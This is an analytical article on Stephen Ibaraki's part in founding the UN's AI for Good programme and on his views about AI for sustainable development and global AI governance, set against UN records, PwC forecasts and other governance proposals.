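# Stephen Ibaraki's views on global AI governance and beneficial AI

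## Who is Stephen Ibaraki, and where has he stated his views on AI?

Stephen Ibaraki is a Canadian venture capitalist, technology speaker and writer who helped start AI for Good, the United Nations programme on using artificial intelligence (AI) for development. He chairs the investment firm REDDS Capital and has held posts in professional computing bodies since 1989. In speeches and articles, he has argued that AI can speed up work on problems such as poverty and disease, and that the UN should help guide the technology.

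He came to the UN through professional bodies. According to his biography on ITU's *AI for Good Brain Trust*, a page about the programme's advisers, he is a past president and chair of the Canadian Information Processing Society (CIPS), the country's national association for information technology. He also founded two groups within the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a federation of computing societies that began with a UNESCO initiative. They are the International Professional Practice Partnership (IP3), where he became vice-chair, and the Industry Council, which he chairs. He also invests in technology start-ups, so he has a financial interest in the rapid spread of AI that he predicts.

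The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched AI for Good with a three-day summit in Geneva in June 2017. According to ITU's *About us*, the programme now runs all year, with more than 50 other UN bodies as partners. It holds competitions for start-ups, trains people in AI and does early work on technical standards. It is meant to help meet the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals on poverty, health, climate and other matters that UN member states adopted in 2015 and aim to reach by 2030.

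Ibaraki's account of how AI for Good began starts with a one-day consultation that the President of the UN General Assembly held in July 2015. The consultation was for the ten-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital technology and development. Companies and associations had three minutes each to speak. Their comments then went into negotiations between governments, which were to agree the final text in December. The ITU calls AI for Good a multi-stakeholder platform. In multi-stakeholder governance, companies, researchers and civil society help governments make rules, though their role can be small, as it was in the WSIS review.

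### How AI for Good began

In *AI for Sustainable Development*, an August 2020 interview in AI Time Journal, Ibaraki said that he introduced AI to the UN in 2015, before member states had adopted the SDGs, and took up the subject with the ITU in May 2016. He then spoke about AI for social good at ITU conferences during 2016, and the first summit followed in June 2017.

For the details, Ibaraki pointed to *The summit of AI for social good*, an article IT World Canada published in the month of the summit. Its author, Dave O'Leary, was a founding managing partner of REDDS and thus Ibaraki's business partner, so the article is hardly an independent check. O'Leary added that Ibaraki arranged a briefing on AI and big data for the technology heads of all UN agencies in October 2015. He also wrote that, some time after the May 2016 talks, Ibaraki brought the ITU together with the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE,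 a $5 million competition for teams using AI on social problems. The XPRIZE Foundation, which ran the competition, became the ITU's co-organiser for the first summit.

UN papers support parts of this. The provisional programme for the 2015 consultation, in UN General Assembly's *Informal Interactive WSIS stakeholder consultation* (2015), lists Ibaraki as a three-minute respondent for IP3 on the third panel. The president's summary of the day, UN General Assembly's *Informal Interactive Stakeholders Consultation* (2015), contains a single remark on AI, in which an unnamed speaker suggested that it needed attention because it might "disrupt" technology and established economic models. That speaker may well have been Ibaraki. The remark appears under the second panel's theme, but the summary groups comments by subject, so a respondent on the third panel could have made it.

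The evidence for the October 2015 briefing is weaker. An undated notice from IMO, the UN's shipping agency, concerns a meeting of the UN agencies' technology network in New York on 21–23 October, whose topics included machine learning. That would fit O'Leary's account, but the notice doesn't mention Ibaraki.

The documents are more reliable from late 2016 onward. Rough captions from ITU's *Artificial Intelligence Talks* (2016) show that Ibaraki moderated a session on AI at the agency's standards assembly in Tunisia on 26 October. The programme from ITU (2016) lists among the speakers Neil Sahota of IBM, who later wrote a book on AI in business with a foreword by Ibaraki. For the summit, ITU's *Steering Committee* names three members: Ibaraki; Amir Banifatemi, who led the AI prize at XPRIZE; and Reinhard Scholl, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau. Ibaraki also moderated the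 welcome address on the opening morning, according to the programme in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017).

ITU and XPRIZE give a different account of the origin. ITU's history page attributes the "spark" to its collaboration with the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE and doesn't mention Ibaraki. In an article published on the ITU site before the 2019 summit, XPRIZE also described the event as a joint creation of the two bodies. These omissions mean little on their own, since institutions often credit one another and leave out the individuals who introduced them.

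The order of events is harder to reconcile. AI Commons' *AI For Good Global Summit 2017*, written by the chair of the summit's design and programming, traces the summit to a meeting between the leaders of XPRIZE and the ITU in early 2016. If that date is right, the two organisations were already talking before Ibaraki went to the ITU in May, and his later introduction cannot have brought them together. The chair was writing about five years later and may have been imprecise about the date. O'Leary wrote much closer to the events, but on behalf of a partner. The AI Commons account thanks a dozen people by name, including Scholl and Frederic Werner of the ITU, but not Ibaraki.

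Several other people are also credited with founding or creating the programme or its summit. In the biographies on the ITU's advisers' page, Ibaraki is "Founder", Banifatemi and Sahota are co-founders, and Werner, who now runs the programme's strategy and operations, is "co-creator" of the summit. GZERO Media's *How AI for Good is tackling the digital divide* (2025) introduces Werner as the summit's co-founder. GEO, an intergovernmental group on earth observation, lists Scholl as co-founder and managing director in its speaker profile *Reinhard Scholl*. The ITU does not seem to have reconciled these biographies. Ibaraki's own profiles often use the title "founder chair outreach", which could mean that he founded the programme or that he was the first chair of its outreach committee.

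The steering committee list is the best evidence for his importance, because it comes from the organiser and names him with one person from each of the two host bodies. By that list, he is one of a handful of founders. The evidence that he is *the* founder is his own account, O'Leary's article and biographies that repeat the title.

### The claim to have been first

CIPS's *Stephen Ibaraki*, the Canadian society's long profile of its former president, includes a July 2020 notice from IFIP's IP3, where Ibaraki held office. The notice calls him the first person to introduce AI to the UN and to address the General Assembly. The claim about the General Assembly needs qualifying, because neither his 2015 event nor his best-documented UN appearance, in 2017, was a plenary session of the Assembly. The first was an informal consultation that the Assembly's president convened, and the second was before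 one of the Assembly's committees and another UN council.

As for being first, other parts of the UN were working on AI at about the same time. On 7 October 2015, Georgia's UN mission and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) held a meeting at UN headquarters on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which included a briefing on AI and autonomous robots. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) reports that 130 people from more than 65 countries attended, and that the institute already had a new programme on the security implications of AI and robotics. Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) lists the philosopher, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, among those who briefed the delegates. UNICRI held another briefing in The Hague on 30 November for states party to the Chemical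 Weapons Convention, and the full title of its *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015) includes AI.

Both meetings came after Ibaraki's July slot, so they do not refute him. But Irakli Beridze, who heads UNICRI's centre for AI and robotics, started earlier, according to his biography on the ITU advisers' page. It dates his work on "one of the first UN programmes on AI" to 2014. That date also comes from a biography, so it deserves the same caution as Ibaraki's. Still, UNICRI came to AI through weapons and crime, and nothing in its account depends on Ibaraki's three-minute comment at a consultation about the internet and development. The papers show, at most, that Ibaraki was among the early advocates for AI in the UN's development work.

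### Where his views are on record

The best independent record of Ibaraki's views comes from a joint meeting of the UN General Assembly's Second Committee (economic and financial matters) and the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), held in New York on the morning of 11 October 2017. The theme was "The Future of Everything", meaning sustainable development in a time of rapid technological change. The UN's announcement, *The Future of Everything*, gives the aim as placing AI on the international agenda and finding ways to use new technology for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs).

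The programme for Ibaraki's panel, ECOSOC's *The future of everything* (2017), lists four other speakers: David Hanson of Hanson Robotics, with the company's humanoid robot Sophia; Rita Kimani of FarmDrive, which helps small farmers get credit; Jeffrey Schnapp of Harvard's metaLAB; and Dickson Despommier, a public health professor at Columbia. Jennifer Strong, host of a *Wall Street Journal* podcast, moderated. The presentations took 50 minutes in total, roughly ten per slot, and 80 minutes of discussion followed.

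There are two UN accounts of the meeting. ECOSOC's *The Future of Everything* (2017) is an informal summary by the two chairs, and the United Nations' *Entrepreneur Urges Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Benefit of All* is a press report. Both paraphrase Ibaraki, and each includes points that the other omits, so neither can be treated as a transcript. They are especially useful because he did not help choose the questions. In the press report he answers delegates from Mauritius, Nigeria and Brazil, among others, so the meeting is one of the few documented occasions when governments raised their doubts with him directly.

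His own writing gives his words directly rather than through someone else's notes. He contributed to Forbes and to the trade publication IT World Canada, and his IT World Canada author page, *Stephen Ibaraki*, lists pieces on AI in finance, AI for Good and responsible leadership. The ITU also hosts a short briefing on AI and the SDGs that he prepared for a 2017 forum. It covers forecasts of data growth and the work of the MIT economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Much of his journalism is about other people. Many of the 2022 Forbes articles in the CIPS list are interviews with prize-winning scientists or reports on student competitions. Two earlier Forbes articles are more relevant to governance. One, from December 2020, is about responsible AI programmes, and the other, from December 2021, is about UNESCO's AI ethics work.

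In some of these articles, Ibaraki writes about his own projects. One IT World Canada piece praises three "global initiatives": AI for Good, an ITU focus group on AI for health, and AI Pioneers, a circle of business executives. He was a vice-chair of the focus group and sat on the founding steering committee of AI Pioneers. Another piece praises the leadership at the AI for Good summit of Microsoft, which has given him awards almost every year since 2006. Such articles are good evidence of what he believes, but not of how well the projects work.

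Interviews are a third source of his views, though Ibaraki has been the interviewer far more often than the subject. According to his CIPS profile, he has conducted more than 1,000 interviews since the 1980s. His own interviewers tend to be friendly. The AI Time Journal interviewer, for example, opened by thanking him and never challenged an answer.

Promotional profiles make up much of the rest. Andersen (2021) called him one of the world's most influential AI experts in *He teaches governments and leaders to use AI*, an announcement of his talk at a Danish business summit. The CIPS profile opens by crediting him with more than 6,000 activities a year, which is over 16 a day. These pages are useful for dates, job titles and quotations from talks not recorded elsewhere.

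The financial figures in these profiles deserve much less trust. An undated biography, ITU's *Stephen Ibaraki*, credits him with influencing more than $10 trillion in sustainable investments. *Planet Reset Post 2020* (2020), a conference page from the engineering society IEEE TEMS, puts the figure at over $100 trillion. The CIPS profile shows part of the change. In April 2020, a notice for one of his talks split the total into $90 trillion of "high return" investments and $10 trillion of sustainable ones; by August, another notice described the entire $100 trillion as sustainable. The $90 trillion probably comes from the Financial Services Roundtable, a trade body whose technology council he chaired. His ITU biography puts the assets its members managed at $92.7 trillion. If so, the number measures the size of the firms he advised, not how much money moved because of his advice. None of these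 profiles explains how the figures were calculated.

Much of what Ibaraki has said is not publicly available. In *Stephen Ibaraki Professional Profile*, he says that more than 95% of his activities fall under non-disclosure agreements or the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. The CIPS profile, the fullest list of his talks, notes "minimal reporting" from 2021, and its later entries are mostly Forbes articles and biographies. The list therefore thins out shortly before ChatGPT brought generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to a mass public in November 2022, when a change in his views would be most interesting. His biography on the ITU advisers' page shows that he kept working on the subject. In autumn 2023 he hosted an event on generative AI for government and spoke at a UN dialogue on human-centred AI, but the entries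 don't record what he said. A 2024 interview on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, is one of the few direct statements from this later period.

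## What does Ibaraki want AI to achieve?

Ibaraki wants governments, companies and researchers to use AI to meet the SDGs. His argument has three steps: every goal depends on technology, AI speeds up technology in every sector, and so people should direct AI at the goals. He was already making it in 2016, when he called AI "central" to achieving the SDGs in an article that also appeared on the XPRIZE site, *Could technical standards for Artificial Intelligence help us achieve the Sustainable Development Goals?*

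In his 2021 interview with Andersen, Ibaraki said, "All of the SDGs require some application of technology". He said nobody can tackle poverty without satellites to track food supplies, or make sense of so much data without AI.

His reasons for thinking that AI speeds everything up are more abstract. In ITU News' *AI for social good* (2017), a magazine issue for the first summit, he described a period of rapid change he calls "A Triple C": automation, time compression (new inventions arriving faster), convergence of biological and digital life, and connectivity. In a 2020 interview with AI Time Journal, he estimated that, because of the pandemic, changes he had expected by 2030 would take four years rather than ten. He gave telemedicine and vaccine development as examples, but no data for the estimate.

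At the October 2017 UN meeting, Ibaraki suggested three practical uses for AI. Satellite images could show where poor people live, machine learning could diagnose patients far from a doctor, and AI could help cut greenhouse gas emissions. In a 2018 ITU interview, *How can we ensure that AI is a force for good?*, he added that the images would show which areas lack resources, so that aid could go there.

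The satellite example also shows where the argument is weakest. With a better map, a government knows where to send help, but someone still has to pay for the help and deliver it. Every goal almost certainly needs "some" technology, but that doesn't mean a lack of technology is what holds each one back. Where the obstacle is money or politics, faster technology may change little.

The evidence he gave at the time was uneven. His article in the ITU magazine covers each of the 17 goals in a sentence or two. Under education, he reported that data analysis had improved graduation rates by 30% among low-income and first-generation college students, because colleges could spot warning signs and step in before students dropped out. Under health, he wrote that 8 billion mobile devices were "being used to diagnose heart, eye and blood disorders", which would have been more than one for every person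 alive. He presumably meant that phones could be used this way.

A year later, in ITU's *Why 'AI for Good' is gaining ground*, he wrote that uses of AI for the SDGs had been hard to find in 2016 but were now proliferating. For poverty, though, he reused his example sentence from 2017, which was still in the future tense.

### The $16 trillion forecast

Ibaraki also makes an economic case for AI. According to the United Nations press report of the 2017 meeting, he said AI would add $16 trillion to GDP by 2030, predicted a 55% gain in GDP between 2017 and 2030, and said 58% of GDP in 2030 would come from "consumer impacts".

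These numbers almost certainly come from *Sizing the prize*, a 2017 report by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. The UN account gives no source, but in it Ibaraki lists assistance, augmentation, automation and autonomous intelligence, which are PwC's four categories of AI.

PwC estimated that AI could make world GDP up to 14% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be, a difference of $15.7 trillion. Higher labour productivity would account for over 55% of AI's contribution between 2017 and 2030. In 2030 itself, 58% of the contribution, or $9.1 trillion, would come from people buying more because products had become better or more personalised. Both percentages are shares of AI's contribution, not of GDP. On PwC's numbers, a 55% rise in world GDP would be worth about $60 trillion, roughly four times its estimate for AI.

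The mistake may not be Ibaraki's, since the UN's note-takers were paraphrasing a short talk. In the 2018 ITU interview, which quotes him directly, he did not repeat the 55% and 58% figures. He again predicted a gain of up to $16 trillion, with a minimum of about 6% for countries and 20% for China. Those percentages are fairly close to PwC's, which ranged from 5.4% in Latin America to 26.1% in China.

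Even when quoted correctly, the estimate provides weaker support than it appears to. PwC labelled it "not growth prediction". Its model isolates AI's effect from other influences on the economy, such as financial crises and trade disputes. The baseline also assumes technology keeps improving at its historical rate. PwC acknowledged that some of AI's contribution might only keep economies on that baseline, as older technologies stop adding to growth.

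The regional figures are a bigger problem for an argument about development. PwC expected about 70% of the gains to go to China and North America. It forecast a gain of 5.6% of GDP for Africa, Oceania and the less developed Asian markets combined, and attributed developing countries' smaller gains to slower adoption of AI. Ibaraki told the UN meeting that China and the United States would probably benefit most, but he also told the delegate from Mauritius that the greatest growth would be in Africa. He may have meant growth in investment or growth from a low base, but if he meant the gains from AI, PwC's forecast doesn't support the claim.

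PwC was writing for companies that it hoped to advise on AI, so it shared Ibaraki's financial interest in the technology's spread. Ibaraki sees investors' involvement as an advantage, because he expects private money to move towards social goals. His 2018 article cites a letter in which Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, tells companies that society expects them to serve a social purpose and asks them to show that they contribute to society. The passage Ibaraki quotes doesn't commit any of BlackRock's money to the SDGs. The article also mentions the computer scientist Andrew Ng's $175 million fund for AI start-ups.

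### Finding and backing projects

Ibaraki's preferred method is to find promising projects, publicise them and help them grow. The best example is his Forbes article of December 2021, which the investment firm MaC Venture Capital reposted as *UNESCO AI Ethics Impacting 2022 Global Startups And Humanity's Billions*. The article opens with UNESCO's new recommendation on AI ethics, but most of it is a list of start-ups and competition winners.

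One of the competitions is the AI for Good Innovation Factory, where Ibaraki was a judge. In the 2021 final, the judges gave first place to DoctorOnCall, a service for video consultations with doctors, and second to Kettle, which uses machine learning to price reinsurance against climate disasters. Talov Studio, which makes communication tools for people with disabilities, won the audience vote with 55%. The other two finalists were Afya Rekod, which manages health records, and RydeSafely, which tests the software in self-driving cars. Ibaraki describes what each product is for but reports no results for any of them.

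The article's longest section covers 100 AI projects that the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), a body under UNESCO's auspices, chose for their relevance to the SDGs. Ibaraki reports that IRCAI's reviewers rated 32 of them "early stage", 52 "promising", 13 "excellent" and 10 "outstanding", but these numbers add up to 107. The United States had 33 projects and the United Kingdom 11. All ten "outstanding" projects had lead organisations in Europe, North America or Taiwan, though some worked in Africa. Those ten were to receive training, advice and mentoring.

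A few of the ten came with numbers. NASA Harvest, a farming programme at the University of Maryland, uses satellites to monitor crops, much like the poverty mapping that Ibaraki described in 2017. Its 2019 crop map of Togo helped run an aid scheme that served more than 50,000 people. This is evidence that the map was used, but it doesn't show how much the map improved the scheme.

Another of the ten, a Canadian cricket farm, shows that selection is a poor guide to later success. Aspire Food Group planned an automated plant in London, Ontario, to raise crickets for protein. Its partner DarwinAI, which Ibaraki had praised in his 2020 interview, supplied software to analyse more than 50 measurements from the plant so that staff could adjust conditions to keep the insects healthy, raise output and cut costs. Ibaraki had already covered the project in February 2021, in IT World Canada's *Supercluster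 cements global leadership in 5th Machine Age with ground-breaking protein production*, whose full headline describes the project as "addressing global food insecurity".

IRCAI made its choice in 2021. According to Food Industry Network's *Insect protein company Aspire Food Group goes into receivership*, Aspire's Ontario cricket plant opened in 2022 and was meant to produce 20,000 tonnes a year of pet-food ingredients and cricket waste for fertiliser. On 6 May 2025 an Ontario court put the company's assets under the control of a receiver, FTI Consulting. Aspire owed nearly C$41.5 million to Farm Credit Canada, a state-owned lender. The Government of Canada's *Aspire Food Group into Receivership*, a briefing note for ministers, records that the agriculture department had also approved up to C$8.5 million for the plant. According to AgFunderNews' *Aspire Food Group's Ontario cricket farm sold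 to new owner*, the receiver found that the plant had run at "significantly less than full capacity". The plant's buyer planned to look for a commercial tenant.

None of this proves that DarwinAI's software failed. The lender blamed "fundamental operational issues" at the plant, which even good software might not have fixed. But the reviewers were judging a design that had not yet produced anything at full scale. Finding out whether the AI worked would have required comparing the plant's yields and costs with and without it. Even if it did work, a plant that sold mainly to pet-food makers was unlikely to do much to reduce hunger.

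### Who would benefit?

At the 2017 meeting, the delegate from Mauritius asked how the gains from AI would "trickle down", reduce poverty and make technology accessible. According to the United Nations report, Ibaraki replied that technology would keep evolving and the challenge of access would eventually solve itself, because AI would probably appear in all devices.

He gave his reasons more fully in the 2018 ITU interview. He said manufacturers were starting to build AI into the chips inside ordinary devices, so people would be able to use it without an internet connection. AI could then spread to places where the infrastructure was still developing. This is a reasonable account of how AI might get around poor networks, but it largely leaves open how people would afford the devices, or how a country's gains from AI would reach its poor.

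Ibaraki sometimes looked beyond the market. When the ITU's delegate asked about universal internet access, he called for stronger partnerships between governments and companies, and more outreach from the UN. But when asked about the distribution of gains, he tended to point to investment and innovation. Nigeria's delegate asked about young people's jobs, and he replied that investors saw Africa as the greatest new opportunity. South Africa's delegate asked how to prevent an unequal division of the benefits, and he said that innovation would create new opportunities.

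Rita Kimani, who spoke after Ibaraki on the panel, said that problems should drive the technology, according to ECOSOC's summary. She asked whether robots would make any difference to farmers in rural Kenya, where she had found that getting credit was one of the biggest problems. Her company, FarmDrive, estimated the risk of lending to farmers from simple data about their revenue. The farmers had no smartphones, so they sent the data by text message from basic phones. Kimani was also selling technology, but she objected to choosing it before identifying the problem.

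Amina Mohammed, the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, had given a similar warning before the panel began. She agreed that technology could improve food security and help local economies, but said it was no "silver bullet" and could worsen inequality if governments managed it badly.

Brazil's delegate went further, arguing that developing countries should be able to produce technology as well as consume it, and that some problems needed political solutions instead of technical ones. One example from the discussion, according to the ECOSOC summary, was inventing vacuum cleaners for polluted oceans when governments could agree to stop the pollution. Ibaraki answered that open-source software and online recruitment of talent would remain widely accessible, and that the UN would be a key facilitator of the debate. Open-source software helps with Brazil's first point, since anyone can build on it,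 but his answer hardly addressed the need for political solutions.

More recent work on finance supports Brazil's argument. *AI's promise requires innovation in governance*, the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's summary of a joint study with the Japanese company Hitachi, accepts that AI can improve credit assessments by drawing on more data, as FarmDrive did. But the researchers thought these gains were unlikely to overcome the structural barriers that keep capital out of some places.

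Nine years after the exchange with Mauritius, access has improved but is still very unequal. ITU (2026) estimates that 2 billion people are offline, down from 2.1 billion in 2025. About 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Coverage is no longer the main obstacle, since 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. Cost matters more in the least developed countries, where a basic mobile data plan takes up 6.1% of average income, about three times the international target of 2%. Small island states, a group that includes Mauritius, met that target for the first time in 2026.

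AI that runs on the device itself would help some people who are offline, but only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind. Ibaraki said "eventually", so these figures don't disprove his claim, but they make it very unlikely that the problem will solve itself by 2030, the deadline for the goals he wants AI to serve.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial that gave students in Sierra Leone, a low-income country, access to Google's AI tutor. The trial included 1,763 students at 12 secondary schools. Researchers randomly assigned half of the 48 mathematics classes to use the tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks, while the other classes continued as normal. Scores in the AI classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the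 60th percentile. The researchers equate this to more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. The 0.26 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the exams without knowing which students had used it. The test is much better evidence for Ibaraki's hopes about education than any of his own examples, but it does not isolate the AI's effect because the comparison classes had no equivalent sessions on computers.

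The trial is less encouraging about who benefits, because students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The benefit grew by about 0.2 for each standard deviation increase in starting score, which implies a gain of roughly 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above average and almost nothing for a student one standard deviation below. All the students had access to the same tutor, so putting AI in every device would not remove this gap.

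Providing access also took work. Teachers had a day of training and planned each lesson, pairs of students shared a tablet or computer, and every school had a monitor who charged the devices and dealt with faults. The researchers wrote that the programme was "not a technological fix", and that helping weaker students would require changes to the teaching as well as better AI.

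## Who does Ibaraki think should govern AI, and by what rules?

Ibaraki wants the UN to bring governments, companies and scientists together to agree on international standards and codes of conduct for AI. At the October 2017 UN meeting, he called the organisation the "perfect vehicle" for making AI a tool for global good, according to ECOSOC's summary. AI was still a new subject at the UN. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of a 2026 meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres recalled that only two other leaders mentioned AI when the General Assembly opened in 2017.

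Ibaraki wanted the UN mainly to bring governments and companies together and facilitate debates about ethics. In ECOSOC's summary, an unnamed panellist, almost certainly Ibaraki, reasoned that companies were interested, but the UN and similar bodies needed to approach them more. The ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* describes the ITU's own work in much the same way, as "convening governments, industry, academia and civil society leaders".

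Ibaraki does not propose in either UN account that the UN license AI systems, inspect them or punish anyone who breaks the rules. He had about ten minutes to speak, so this doesn't show that he opposed such powers. But he had a clear chance to propose them when, according to the United Nations press report, the representative of Global Pulse, the UN's data initiative, said AI had "as much potential for good or harm as nuclear energy" and urged a stronger approach to governance. Ibaraki replied that people should give more thought to assessing technology and building skills, and that all stakeholders must address unintended consequences. David Hanson, the robot maker on the panel, was less cautious and said the world should keep using every available tool without waiting for regulation.

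Brazil's delegate asked for more thought about who decides on ethics and values, and mentioned privacy and the military use of robots, on which governments disagree. Ibaraki answered that the UN would facilitate and that scientists were encouraging a broad dialogue, but he didn't say who would decide. Later in the discussion, Jeffrey Schnapp of Harvard came a little closer to an answer. He wanted a universal code of values and "proper leadership" to decide on it, though he didn't say who the leaders should be either.

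Zambia's delegate wanted a global governance system with universal codes of conduct. Ibaraki also wanted codes, but the press report records no answer from him about the system. In that report, he answered only Zambia's other question, about taxing the work of robots, saying that many high-level discussions had already covered taxation. According to ECOSOC's summary, others also called for a global framework that would apply the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious harm before there is proof that it will happen. The summary also records the objection that a rule to "do no harm" is hard to apply because the unintended effects of an invention are hard to predict.

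### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

Ibaraki told the meeting that AI might pick up human biases. He therefore proposed that international standards and codes of conduct follow the principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART). He may have borrowed the acronym from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who used it for the same principles in 2017.

Neither UN account defines accountability, responsibility or transparency, and people often use the first two interchangeably. In AI ethics, accountability usually means that someone must explain and justify what a system does. Responsibility means that particular people have duties, such as testing the system and correcting its errors. Transparency means outsiders can find out how the system works, what data it learned from and how often it is wrong.

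Suppose a clinic uses AI to look for skin cancer in photographs, a version of the remote diagnosis that Ibaraki recommended. The developer trained the system mostly on pictures of light skin, so it misses 20% of cancers on dark skin but only 5% on light skin. If nine in ten of the cancers are on light skin, the overall miss rate is 6.5%, which hides the problem. Transparency would require the developer to publish both rates and describe the training pictures. Under the principle of responsibility, the developer would have to test the system on dark skin before selling it, and a named doctor at the clinic would have to monitor its results and stop using it if necessary. Under accountability, if the system missed a cancer, the developer and the clinic would have to explain to the patient why they had thought it was good enough.

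ART does not specify how large a gap between the two rates is acceptable or who pays the patient. A technical standard could, for example, set a maximum gap and a minimum number of test pictures for each skin tone. Liability rules, which Ibaraki also asked the international community to consider, would determine who pays.

He gave few details of those rules. When Sierra Leone's delegate asked how producers would keep robots from acquiring the "worst of human values", he pointed to agreements in the European Parliament on liability, employment and ethical conduct. He probably meant the Parliament's February 2017 resolution on robotics, which asked the European Commission to propose liability rules but did not create any.

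The ITU still uses standards for the purpose Ibaraki had in mind. In *Together for AI for Good*, its head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin (2026), described a standard as the way to "take a value and build it into the way AI actually operates". Her example was AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, for instance by buying and selling. Agents have no passports or ID numbers, so the ITU is bringing experts together to develop standards for identifying them. This would help with accountability, because a bank that loses money to an agent first needs to know whose agent it was.

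The main objection to this approach is that it relies on soft law, meaning standards, codes and recommendations that are not legally binding. A developer that ignored a code based on ART might lose customers or get bad publicity, but it would not be fined unless a government had also written the code into law.

### Responsible AI in companies

In February 2021, Ibaraki wrote about what companies should do in *What you need for responsible leadership and innovation in 2021*, an article for IT World Canada. He cited a count by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, of more than 300 AI "principles, frameworks, policy, and regulatory initiatives". With so many available, he thought the priority was "operationalization", which he defined as "taking principles into useful practice". He also thought there was little time. He cited the consulting firm McKinsey, which put AI adoption at 50%,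 and the World Economic Forum, which expected more than 80% by 2025. Ibaraki predicted that adoption could reach that level as early as 2023.

The article's list of things for companies to consider starts with the three ART principles and adds more than a dozen others. Some of the additions would help the patient in the skin cancer example. One is vicarious liability, which makes employers legally responsible for their employees' mistakes. Ibaraki applies it to the owner of an AI system, so the clinic might have to pay for the system's errors. Two others are contestability, which would let the patient challenge an automated decision, and human control over such decisions.

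The list has no rule for resolving conflicts between items. To compare error rates by skin tone, for instance, the clinic has to record patients' skin tone, which helps fairness but somewhat reduces privacy. Ibaraki wrote that companies achieve responsible leadership when they implement the items "thoughtfully and with care", but that standard doesn't specify what an executive should measure.

His most practical recommendation was certification. He praised AI Global, a non-profit that was working with the World Economic Forum and a University of Toronto institute on independent oversight of AI systems. Its executive director, Ashley Casovan, said in the article that private certification often arrives sooner than government regulation and can add to it. She cited as precedents LEED, which certifies green buildings, and UL, which certifies product safety.

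Certification would turn principles into requirements that a product can fail to meet. A certifier could test the skin cancer system on its own photographs and refuse a certificate if the system missed too many cancers on dark skin. But the developer could still sell the system, so the certificate would matter only if clinics, insurers or governments required it.

Ibaraki also recommended the Global AI Action Alliance, which the World Economic Forum had announced a month earlier. Its aims included developing a certification mark, reducing bias in AI systems and helping legislators in different countries learn from one another. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, co-chaired its steering committee, so a company that sells AI was helping to lead a body that planned to certify AI systems. Multistakeholder governance often involves this trade-off, since the companies that understand the systems best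 also stand to gain from lenient rules.

Much of the rest of the article is about corporate purpose in general. The organizations Ibaraki presents as models include networks of chief executives, the World Food Programme and a Thai company building a "smart" community. The main AI company among them is DarwinAI, whose tools explain how a system reaches its results and estimate when to trust it. He doesn't describe a company finding and fixing bias in its AI, the kind of example readers would need most to put principles into practice.

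### From UNESCO to national rules

In late 2021, soon after UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI, Ibaraki called it a "foundational global agreement" in a Forbes article that MaC Venture Capital reposted. He wrote that it "filters into national and international policies" and from there into guidance for every industry. For example, a health ministry might copy a fairness principle into its rules for buying diagnostic software, and developers would have to comply or lose the sale.

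This is a better answer to the enforcement problem than anything he said in 2017, because a national government can fine a company and UNESCO can't. It also partly answers Brazil's question about who decides the values, since governments adopted the text. Its weakness is that a UNESCO recommendation doesn't bind the states that adopt it, so each government can choose how much of it to put into law. Ibaraki named no country that had used the Recommendation in its laws, though it was probably too early for examples.

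The same article mentions his work at IFIP, the federation of computing societies, where he says "ethics and trustworthy IT professionalism" are a priority. Professional standards apply to the people who build AI rather than to the finished product. A code could, for instance, require engineers to refuse to release a diagnostic tool that nobody had tested on dark skin. Doctors take such codes seriously partly because they can lose their licence. Most countries don't require a licence to write software, so an engineer expelled from a computing society could usually keep working.

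### The licensing alternative

The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies global futures, has explored much stronger powers for the UN. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) deals only with civilian AGI, whereas Ibaraki's proposals covered AI in general. Under the Millennium Project's requirements, governments would license AGI systems, and a new UN agency would certify each country's licensing procedure. A developer would first have to prove that its system was safe and followed recognised values. Outside experts would then inspect it unannounced, and software inside the system would report to regulators continuously. If a developer repeatedly broke the rules, governments and the UN agency could restrict its supply of chips and electricity.

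Soft law would still have a use under this scheme, since the report suggests UNESCO's values as one of the benchmarks governments could check systems against. UNESCO would then supply the principles, as Ibaraki hoped, and the licence would give developers a strong reason to follow them.

The Millennium Project tested these ideas on an online panel at the end of 2023, and 229 people answered at least one question. Only 39% gave national licensing procedures a 9 or 10 out of 10 as part of the design, compared with 70% for a way to switch off an AGI that violated its operating rules. The panel also rated five models of global governance. For effectiveness, 47% gave a high or very high rating to a UN AGI agency that shared some work with the ITU and other bodies, and 51% gave one to a multistakeholder body with narrow AI tools to help it carry out the rules. The panel came largely from the Millennium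 Project's own network, and the four-point gap is too small to show that it preferred one model to the other.

Some participants doubted that the UN could enforce anything, because it had not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons or landmines and could not make countries keep their promises on greenhouse gases. One thought that trade blocs and military alliances had far more leverage over research, while another called the UN the only feasible place for governance open to everyone. These doubts are a bigger problem for licensing than for Ibaraki's approach, because a convener doesn't need the power to punish, although without that power it can't stop a developer that ignores it.

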